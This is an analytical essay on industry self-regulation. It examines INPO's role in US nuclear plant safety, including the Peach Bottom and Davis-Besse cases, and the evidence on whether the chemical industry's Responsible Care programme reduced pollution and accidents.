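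NEIL gives utilities a more direct reason to watch one another. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what insurers paid to the public. Property insurance covers this kind of damage, and because NEIL is a mutual insurer, a large claim uses up money that belongs to all its members. Utilities that give NEIL access to INPO's reports are therefore protecting their own funds. But their largest losses after an accident might come from stricter regulation and cancelled projects, which neither property nor liability insurance covers. Wallace counts 100 new plants cancelled after Three Mile Island, although slower growth in demand for electricity also contributed.

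### The NRC's part

Utilities take INPO's criticism more seriously because the NRC can close a plant. INPO's link to the NRC is most formal in training, where the NRC accepts the accreditation that INPO manages. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which INPO organises, makes the accreditation decisions. In 2007 each board panel had five members, and no more than two could come from utilities.

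The board can put a training programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. A utility that loses accreditation must explain the reasons to the NRC, which will inspect the plant immediately if those reasons involve a breakdown in training or a significant safety problem. The NRC can then issue orders. Outsiders hold most of the votes on these accreditation decisions, which can bring in the NRC, whereas a board of utility executives oversees INPO's plant evaluations.

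### Peach Bottom, 1985 to 1988

INPO's dealings with the Philadelphia Electric Company show how these pressures worked against a large member. The company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and owned a second nuclear station at Limerick. In December 1985 an INPO study concluded that the company's performance was still declining, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The following January, Pate, then INPO's president, wrote to J. Lee Everett, the company's chairman and chief executive, calling standards at Peach Bottom "unacceptably low".

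The NRC was unhappy with the plant too. In June 1986 it issued a $200,000 penalty for violations that resulted from mistakes by four licensed operators. Its executive director wrote to the company's chairman about the operators' inattention to detail, failure to follow procedures and complacency.

Nine months later the plant was still badly run. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would operate them safely. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists control-room operators' inattention to their duties among the reasons. Stello (1988), the agency's executive director, wrote in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the order came after NRC investigators had confirmed information about the plant. INPO had recognised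 the low standards more than a year earlier, but the shutdown order came from the NRC.

Everett responded with an open letter to employees in the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, which promised management changes to address the causes of the decline. INPO was not satisfied. On 11 January 1988 Pate sent a letter reviewing INPO's past evaluations of Peach Bottom and the plant's serious performance problems. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January. In his covering letter, Austin (1988) wrote that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues".

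He resigned five days later. Three Mile Island Alert (2019) links his resignation to the publication of an unusually critical INPO report, which called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed its management. Everett also lost his position. By September the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, who is named in a letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) to the NRC.

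INPO was willing to attack the leaders of a company that helped fund it, but it is less clear that its criticism led to their removal. By the time Austin resigned, the reactors had been idle for ten months and the company needed the NRC's approval to restart them, so directors might have replaced both men anyway. Two years earlier, when the reactors were still running and the public had not seen INPO's criticism, Pate's warning had no comparable effect.

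### Keeping the reports confidential

INPO says it keeps its reports secret because plant workers speak more frankly in private. Publication might also lead evaluators to soften their language. Members therefore agree not to distribute the reports outside their companies or use them for commercial advantage, and to avoid bringing them into lawsuits.

The regulator, the NRC, has more access to INPO's plant evaluations than the public does. INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read their evaluations on site, and NRC staff can observe some evaluations if the utility agrees. This gives the government some way to check INPO's work, but it does not help people who live near a plant or investors in the company.

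Secrecy also prevents INPO from using public criticism to put pressure on utilities. Peach Bottom's managers could ignore a private warning, but public criticism from their own industry would have been much harder to ignore. If INPO published every report, however, it might learn less about the next plant in trouble. As a compromise, it could publish the grades and keep the interviews private. Utilities might still contest their grades instead of correcting the problems, and INPO's record provides no evidence either way.

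A court considered part of this question in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group critical of nuclear power, had asked the NRC to release INPO reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The reports analyzed safety problems at plants and were separate from the graded evaluations. INPO had given them to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent.

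The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC, holding that the government can withhold commercial information that a firm has supplied voluntarily if the firm would not customarily make it public. Otherwise, the court reasoned, firms would stop volunteering information. Four of the eleven judges dissented. One of them, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote that courts would no longer check independently whether a firm's custom of secrecy was reasonable. The ruling reduced the risk that documents INPO shared with the NRC would become public. The judges did not have to decide whether secrecy makes plants safer.

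### The reluctant start-ups of 2026

INPO developed its methods among utilities that ran similar large reactors and seldom competed with one another. In 2026 it is trying to recruit companies that plan to build new types of reactor. There are dozens of these companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, and most have never built a reactor. Nine are taking part in a Department of Energy pilot programme. When Camacho reported on them in April, only one of the nine, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which is a looser arrangement than the membership that utilities hold.

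Of the eight companies asked about their plans, Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part. The other four either did not reply or did not say whether they would join.

Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to the company, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had settled how it would oversee commercial microreactors (very small reactors). He also questioned how INPO's model would apply to them. In the meantime, Aalo would use INPO's best practices. A company that uses the practices without joining is free riding to some extent, though Aalo has a fair point that INPO built its standards around much larger reactors.

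Scott Morris, an industry consultant and former NRC official, suggested a simpler reason. Start-ups question any expense that does not directly contribute to profit, and newcomers are more likely to regard INPO's work as red tape because they have not seen how it can make a plant more reliable.

Place replied that an accident at one company would endanger the whole industry if its members did not work together, and that cooperation lowers costs. He acknowledged that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors, but said it had helped bring a next-generation reactor into operation in China. INPO has invited newcomers onto a committee where they can influence how it works with them. By April, eleven reactor vendors had joined its supplier programme, seven more had signed confidentiality agreements and five were in early talks. Place said these were most of the leading companies in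 the market, and that the few INPO had not yet spoken to included some in the pilot programme.

Several of the pressures that make utilities comply are weaker for microreactor start-ups. A start-up with no operating plant has no INPO grade to defend in front of other chief executives. The shared premium under the Price-Anderson Act applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, far larger than a microreactor, so a company that runs only microreactors would not have to pay for an accident elsewhere. An accident at one of its own reactors could still damage the reputation of every utility in INPO.

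The NRC is relying more on the industry's own efforts. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has defended plans to inspect plants less often by saying that the industry already has a very strong safety culture. That argument is weaker for companies outside INPO, which would have neither its evaluations nor a long operating record. Insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so they may eventually push these companies to join. Many of the start-ups are still years from generating electricity.

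## Did the nuclear body make reactors safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO's founding, and the main measures of routine safety improved too. INPO's contribution is uncertain because every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it and much else changed in the same years.

### What improved, and by how much

A reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically when conditions go outside set limits. Engineers call this a scram, and an unplanned one usually means something has malfunctioned. Unplanned automatic scrams fell by almost 90 per cent between 1980 and 1995, according to Nuclear Energy Institute figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). A slide Ellis showed in 2015 gives the longer change as "7/0", without units but apparently in scrams per reactor per year. The zero must be a median or a rounded figure,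 since some reactors still scram. INPO's chapter for the NRC reports that scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

Reactors also produce a larger share of the electricity they could. A plant's capability factor is the percentage of its maximum output that it could have supplied after subtracting losses within its managers' control, such as breakdowns. It was apparently about 63 per cent when INPO began, according to the same slide. The industry's median reached 82.6 per cent in 1995, stayed close to 91 per cent from 2007 to 2014, and was above 93 per cent at the end of 2024.

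Capacity factor, a similar measure, compares a plant's actual output with its maximum, so it also falls when customers need less power. Jack Devanney, who wants insurers' inspectors to replace the NRC and gives INPO much of the credit for safer plants, concedes that much of the rise in capacity factors in the 1980s came from demand catching up after utilities had built more plants than they needed.

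Neither factor measures safety directly. Good maintenance raises output by preventing breakdowns, but managers can also raise output for a while by postponing repairs. In the late 1980s a National Academies panel described evidence that well-managed plants had both higher output and fewer safety problems, though the evidence was not statistically significant.

The figures for workers are less complete. INPO reports that the industry's collective radiation dose (the sum of all workers' doses) and its rate of industrial accidents are both steady and near their all-time lows, but it gives no numbers for either. Ellis's slide also has the figure "1/6th", which may mean that radiation dose fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

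Progress has been uneven. The seven indicators in the NRC's *Performance Indicators for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* generally improved in the mid-1980s, but by mid-1989 six of them had levelled off or risen slightly. INPO now wants the industry to halve the number of consequential events from its 2021 level, and admits that this is proving difficult.

A falling scram count can also be misleading. In September 1989 INPO's president wrote to the NRC that pressure over scrams and forced shutdowns could lead operators into unsafe practices. For example, an operator worried about the plant's record might hesitate to stop a reactor that should be stopped.

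All these measures count fairly common events, but a meltdown, the accident INPO exists to prevent, is too rare to judge by counting. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, a record of roughly 4,500 reactor-years (about 95 reactors over 47 years). This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the industry would still have about a 5 per cent chance of such a record if the true rate were one meltdown in every 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years nationwide.

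### Why it is hard to credit INPO

INPO's effect on safety is hard to measure because no similar firms stayed out of it to serve as a comparison. Comparing the industry before and after 1979 doesn't isolate INPO's effect either, because many other changes followed Three Mile Island. For example, the NRC set requirements for the number and qualifications of control-room operators on each shift. By Ellis's count, utilities had also ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978, so many plants were new or unfinished when INPO began, and their operators would have learned from experience without it.

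INPO's work and the NRC's also overlap. The NRC's reactor oversight programme uses operating data that INPO collects, and each body acts on problems that the other finds. If a plant improves after both have criticised it, an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

A researcher might instead compare INPO's own members, since it gives weak plants more attention than good ones. If the weak plants improved faster, this could suggest that INPO's attention helped. But a plant that gets a poor grade partly through bad luck will probably do better next time, whatever INPO does. The NRC also watches weak plants more closely, which could also explain faster improvement. INPO reports that far fewer plants receive low grades than a decade ago, but it awards those grades itself and keeps them confidential.

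Early on, the National Academies panel noted that the NRC was relying more on industry initiatives in training and management, and asked, "Is this wise?" The panel knew of no research on whether the NRC's detailed rules or its reliance on self-regulation produced safer plants. It proposed case studies comparing rules the NRC imposed with matters it left to the industry. These could have tested part of INPO's contribution even though every utility was a member.

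### The sale of half the plants

Economists have tested one rival explanation, a change of ownership. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American electricity markets opened to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Regulated utilities could largely pass their costs on to customers, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices, so they lost revenue whenever a reactor was shut down.

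Some policymakers feared that these owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this using a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change at the reactors that utilities sold and subtracts the change over the same period at those they kept. If accidents fell by 30 per cent at the sold reactors and by 20 per cent at the others, the method would attribute only the extra 10 percentage points to the sales. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

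Hausman looked at unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' radiation exposure. She adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology. All four measures improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but she found no sign that the sales had made plants less safe.

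Hausman suggests that the new owners improved management and maintenance because a safety problem could cause a long and expensive shutdown. INPO membership cannot explain the difference between the two groups, since the operators of all the reactors were members. If her result is right, a change in owners' incentives improved safety even though the same bodies still oversaw the plants.

The result is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of such research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, they found no significant effect. A real improvement in management should not depend so heavily on two years. Hausman defended her work in *Comment* (2019). The finding that sold reactors produced more electricity has held up better. Karney's *Electricity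 Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed it with additional years of data.

The sales came too late to explain most of the fall in scrams. The median sale was in 2001, and scrams had already fallen by almost 90 per cent by 1995. But the sales may explain much of the later rise in output. Hausman cites research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that generation at the sold plants rose by 10 percentage points. If half the industry gained that much relative to the rest, the average would rise by about 5 points. The median capability factor rose by about 9 points between 1995 and 2007. The comparison is rough because generation and capability factor are different measures, but it suggests that INPO should not get credit for all of the increase.

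### Davis-Besse, 2002

In early 2002 FirstEnergy shut its Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for refuelling and inspection. It found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's head, the heavy steel lid over the fuel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked from cracked nozzles in the head. The hole was 4 by 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only a stainless-steel liner at the bottom of the hole held in the pressurised cooling water.

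NRC inspectors found evidence that the corrosion had begun by 1998. The company had a programme for cleaning off boric acid and inspecting the metal, but the NRC said staff had not carried it out effectively and had missed several chances to find the damage. A reactor can run normally while its lid corrodes, so a plant in this condition might still have few scrams and a high capability factor.

INPO's earlier evaluations of Davis-Besse are confidential, so its part in the failure is hard to judge. If it visited about every two years, as it does now, at least one evaluation took place while the reactor head was corroding. Its team may have missed the signs, or criticised the plant's management without effect. Either way, INPO's system of visits, grades and pressure from other chief executives did not get the problem fixed.

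The industry also had warnings. Boric acid had caused similar corrosion twice in 1987, and the industry and the NRC specifically discussed possible extensive damage to a vessel head in 1993, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. A task force concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on what they knew from other plants, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Passing on such lessons is one of INPO's main jobs, so its criticism of the industry applies at least partly to INPO.

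Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse had essentially the same failure, according to Devanney. The shift supervisor worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but nobody told the rest of the industry, so the operators at Three Mile Island did not know that they only had to isolate a valve that had stuck open. INPO was supposed to prevent such lapses in communication. By 2002 the industry knew about boric acid corrosion, and the remaining difficulty was getting a plant to act on that knowledge.

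INPO's confidential report on the damage, leaked to the *New York Times* in November 2002, blamed the plant for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). Two years later INPO issued *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Safety culture here means values and behaviour that make safety an organisation's overriding priority. INPO's evaluators now examine a plant's safety culture on every visit and discuss it with the utility's chief executive.

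The NRC also made changes. According to the NRC, a group of its senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations. Outsiders can compare these recommendations with what the agency later did, but they have much less information about whether INPO's evaluations got better at finding plants like Davis-Besse.

### INPO or the NRC?

Devanney claims that INPO is far more effective than the NRC, and that plants would run just as safely if the NRC disappeared. He argues that INPO's inspectors are experienced plant operators with a stake in the result. In a comment under his essay, someone who had apparently worked at a plant recalls that staff would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they thought it was justified.

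This is a plausible account of how INPO influences plants, but Devanney offers no data that separate its effect from the NRC's. Staff may want to please INPO partly to avoid trouble with the NRC. Devanney also calls INPO a bloated monopoly. He thinks the big utilities control it and do not welcome new competitors.

The opposing view is that INPO worked only because the NRC could shut down a plant. Events at Peach Bottom support this view, as INPO's private warning had little visible effect there until the NRC closed the reactors. Ellis also calls self-regulation "not sufficient". Hausman thinks strict regulation is necessary because owners have limited liability. Hausman also thinks safety at the sold plants may have improved only because a regulator could make an unsafe plant expensive to own.

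But the power to shut plants does not guarantee safety either. The NRC had that power in 1979, and it did not prevent Three Mile Island. The agency later considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down. FirstEnergy objected that the plant could run safely until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The reactor therefore kept running with a badly corroded head after NRC staff had raised concerns about it.

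INPO says it has persuaded companies to shut down plants, which suggests that it can achieve something without the NRC stepping in. But the companies knew that the NRC could close their plants if they refused.

The two claims could both be true, since INPO could do most of the daily work of improving plants and still depend on the NRC's power to deal with a company that ignores INPO. No American utility has run a reactor under INPO without NRC regulation, so there is no direct evidence of how INPO would perform alone.

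### How much credit INPO deserves

Routine operation has almost certainly become safer since 1980. The fall in scrams is too large to be explained by how scrams are defined, and several other measures also improved. INPO probably contributed. It trains operators, circulates lessons from accidents and sends experienced people to find faults. It would be surprising if decades of this work had no effect. The size of that effect is unknown, and INPO could be the main cause of the improvement or a modest addition to what the NRC and experience would have achieved anyway.

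It is less clear that INPO reduced the risk of catastrophic accidents. They are too rare to show a trend, and the Davis-Besse plant came close to a serious one after more than 20 years of INPO evaluations.

Reactor start-ups that have not joined INPO may provide better evidence, because they could become the first comparison group for its members. But their reactors will be much smaller and newer than the members' reactors, so even a large difference in safety would be hard to interpret. The NRC's plan to inspect plants less often could also show how much INPO depends on the NRC. But if the agency cuts inspections everywhere at once, researchers will again have no unaffected plants for comparison.

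## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner or safer?

Most chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care, so researchers can compare members with non-members, which they cannot do for INPO. Members did not cut toxic emissions faster than other companies, and a study that corrected for who chose to join found that membership increased pollution. Members may have had fewer serious accidents in the programme's early years, though the evidence for this is weaker.

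### Bhopal and the codes

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent, according to industry polling cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). In December 1984, gas leaked from a plant in Bhopal belonging to the American company Union Carbide, and the company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, had a leak soon afterwards. The industry's trade association wanted to improve the public's view of chemical safety and expected stricter regulation, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft.

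American companies took up the Canadian producers' idea because of Bhopal. Their association first responded in 1985 with a narrower programme on emergency planning and communication with neighbours. It adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

The American version of Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes that together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergencies, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), employees' health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship (looking after a chemical once customers have it).

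The codes specified practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste and emissions but did not specify their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. At first members had no deadline for putting the practices in place, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any individual company was doing, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the association's board told members to put all the practices in place by the end of 1999. It also began giving the names of lagging companies to one of its committees, so that directors and staff could urge them to do more. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members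 on parts of their performance and send them the ranking. Seventeen years earlier, INPO had given its members' chief executives comparative figures on every plant.

The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but according to Nash, it said it had never expelled anyone. Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve, so the lack of expulsions somewhat understates how demanding the programme was. But a member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

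The association had reasons to be lenient with its members. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. Dues also rose with chemical sales, so expelling a large company would have cost the association far more than expelling a small one.

Members were supposed to tell the public about their environmental and safety policies, but most plants did not fully do so when outsiders tested them. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about these policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing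 and able to provide the information.

### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories have reported their emissions of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their sample covered 1987 to 1996 and included 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

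King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because simply adding up the pounds would treat all chemicals as equally harmful. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for a relatively harmless one like isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

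Large plants also tend to emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. For each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be large, focused on chemicals and in the industry's dirtier branches. King and Lenox found that they also tended to pollute more than similar companies and to be better known, judging by which names and brands business students recognised.

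Economists call it adverse selection when a programme attracts the worst performers. Responsible Care may have appealed to heavy polluters because, after an accident, a member could argue in court that it had followed accepted practice. Membership also made companies look more alike, so campaigners would find it harder to single out the dirtiest. Heavy polluters may also have joined to learn from cleaner companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

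King and Lenox found that heavy polluters did not improve quickly once they joined. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The gap was about 0.045 standard deviations a year after adjusting for size, earlier emissions and other differences. This is small, but too large to attribute easily to chance.

The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox added fixed effects, which remove any permanent differences between companies. But that test was based on little information, because it could detect an effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996.

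The study also found that from 1990, after the programme began, the average annual rate of decline in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. This difference remained significant with fixed effects. It suggests that whatever sped up the industry's progress after 1989 mostly affected companies outside the programme.

King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have pushed non-members to improve by turning campaigners' attention towards them. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss some of the programme's benefit. King and Lenox's data cannot distinguish this from other explanations, such as new regulations that affected non-members more.

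### Correcting for the choice to join

Self-selection could still bias the comparison, because companies that chose to join the programme may differ from those that did not. Companies that joined because they found pollution hard to cut would improve slowly even if the programme helped them, while those that joined because they were already planning to cut it would improve quickly even if the programme did nothing.

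Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the effect of being the sort of company that joins. An instrumental variable affects whether a company joins, and affects pollution at its plants only through that decision.

An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, since it must do some of the work the programme requires anyway. Joining would bring in all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey regulators have no authority over. Pressure in New Jersey can therefore affect whether the Louisiana plant is a member without directly affecting its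 pollution.

As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of plants whose owners face strict rules elsewhere belong to members, compared with 40 per cent of other plants. The plants whose owners face strict rules emit 103 units of pollution on average, and the others emit 100. If the rules elsewhere affect these plants only through membership, the 20-percentage-point difference in membership has produced the 3 extra units, so membership adds 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15 units, to a plant's emissions. The researchers used several instruments at once and adjusted for differences such as the plants' size and neighbourhood.

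This approach does not work for companies with only one plant. For those, the researchers used facts such as whether the company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

The published study covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with statistically similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of this size would cancel three to four years of progress. Growth in members' output does not seem to explain the increase, because membership also raised pollution relative to the size of a plant's operations by 15.1 per cent.

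Membership could increase pollution if it relieved companies of outside pressure. King and Lenox suggested that a company might join to placate its critics and then put less effort into environmental management. Neither study observed managers doing this, so it remains only a possible explanation.

The lack of a reduction is more certain than the size of the increase. The earlier draft used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and found no reduction on average. It found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in the intensity of air pollution, but only in some versions of the analysis.

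The result also depends on the instruments. In the Dow example, the method assumes that the Louisiana plant learns nothing useful from the clean-up in New Jersey. If it did learn something, its pollution would fall, and the method would wrongly attribute the fall to Responsible Care. That error would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain a finding of harm. But if Dow instead moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the extra pollution in Louisiana to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their instruments gave consistent answers, which can expose a bad instrument but can't prove that all of them are good.

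### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers found a more encouraging result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies, again between 1988 and 2001. It counts 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers must report to the federal workplace safety agency.

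Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give accident rates of 1.59 a year per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. This difference doesn't show that Responsible Care made plants less safe, because a large plant that handles dangerous chemicals tends to have more accidents than a small one that does not, whatever its managers do.

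To correct for this, the researchers needed something that made companies join but did not affect their accidents. They chose the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required companies to control these pollutants, so Responsible Care's pollution code would add little cost for a company that emitted a lot of them. The equipment for controlling them, such as an incinerator for waste gases, would do little to prevent falls or explosions.

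With this correction, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. For accidents that involved leaks, fires or explosions, or breaches of safety rules related to the programme's codes, membership prevented 5.75 for every 100 plants, a fall of 85.9 per cent.

Those two estimates are hard to reconcile. The second group of accidents is part of the first, so the programme could have prevented more accidents in the second group than in total only if it also caused many accidents of other kinds. Members had only about 0.4 other accidents a year for every 100 plants, which is too few to explain the difference, so at least one of the estimates must be far off.

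Both figures are also imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. The researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The first estimate implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents a year for every 100 plants, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants.

A second method, propensity score matching, produced a much smaller estimate of the benefit. It compares members' plants with non-members' plants that were about as likely to be in the programme, judging by their recorded characteristics. On this comparison, membership prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. This estimate is easier to believe, but matching cannot correct for differences missing from the data, such as how seriously managers already took safety.

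Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that even the smaller reduction in accidents saved $180 million a year. That assumes about seven fewer accidents a year across members' 1,037 plants, each of which would have caused $26 million of property damage. The estimate is probably too high, because the accident count includes events that might injure workers without destroying much equipment.

Any benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues used a similar method on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and comparable non-members. They suggest that the programme worked mainly in its early years, or that other companies later caught up. The original estimate may also have been too favourable.

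### Why safety might improve when pollution does not

Both 2013 results could be right, because companies have stronger reasons to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and attracts reporters. It can also lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. The harm from routine emissions falls mainly on other people, who may not notice it or be able to trace it to a particular plant. Federal law did not restrict some of the chemicals that companies had to report.

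Barnett and King studied share prices and found that an accident at one company also hurt others, at least before the programme. Members therefore had more reason to press one another about safety than about emissions that the public overlooked.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that accidents may be cheaper to prevent than emissions are to cut. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention to hazards and correcting mistakes, and workers will usually cooperate because their own safety is at stake. Cutting emissions often requires a company to redesign its production process or buy new equipment. Responsible Care made chief executives sign annual reports and brought them to regional meetings where leading companies could press the laggards. This might well persuade an executive to take safety more seriously, but perhaps not to spend millions of dollars on pollution controls.

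This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results. The difference it explains may also come partly from their methods, since the evidence on accidents is weaker than the evidence on pollution.

### Outside auditors

King and Lenox concluded that a programme like Responsible Care probably needs penalties administered by well-informed outsiders. The association had taken a small step in this direction in the mid-1990s, when it offered members an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked that a company had the right systems but not whether they worked. For instance, it would confirm that the company had a written plan for a chemical spill on the road, without judging whether the plan was any good.

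By 2002 the programme needed a new purpose. Laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of its original requirements, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Companies that had adopted all the practices had nothing further to do, and some were distancing themselves from the programme. That June, the association approved compulsory third-party certification, in which an outside auditor checks a company's compliance.

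Accredited auditors now had to examine each member's headquarters and a selection of its plants. Members had to complete the first round between 2005 and 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. King later wrote that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

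The change allowed researchers to test whether outside auditors made a difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It used difference-in-differences to compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification became compulsory, and instrumental variables to correct for self-selection. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. In the paper's 2013 draft, emissions were falling at both groups of plants, but members' plants emitted more throughout, and their emissions did not start to fall faster after 2005.

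*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents, using data on 1,136 plants belonging to 566 companies, also from 1996 to 2010. It found no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were.

The accident result is less informative because serious accidents are rare. In the larger sample that Li and colleagues used for their 2014 draft, members' plants had only about 55 accidents in 16 years, and none in 2004 or 2009. With so few accidents, certification would have needed a very large effect for it to be detectable.

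Timing could also have hidden an effect in both studies. The association announced certification in 2002, so some companies may have improved before 2005 to prepare for their audits. A comparison of the years before and after 2005 would count those improvements as part of the old programme. The researchers also lacked membership records for 2002 to 2004. Li and colleagues report that the association refused repeated requests for these records, so they had to assume that companies listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been members in between.

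One reason to expect little from certification is that the auditors certify only that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress. They do not require it to meet any particular emissions level, so a company could pass with a well-run system and modest goals.

Research on ISO 14001, the model for the association's certification, is somewhat more favourable. Vidovic and colleagues describe two of the more systematic studies, which found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Those plants' owners had generally chosen to seek a certificate, while the chemical association's members had to get one or leave. Certification may be more effective for companies that want it, or those companies might have improved without it, which is the self-selection problem again.

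The earlier finding on pollution therefore still held after certification. Certification may have made members' claims about their management systems more trustworthy, but these studies did not test that.

### The industry's case and the critics'

The association presented certification as a way to increase public confidence in a programme whose members had previously graded themselves. It also requires members to publish environmental information, which lets outsiders follow a company's progress. But a decline in members' emissions is not by itself evidence that Responsible Care works, because toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole chemical industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and non-members contributed to that fall.

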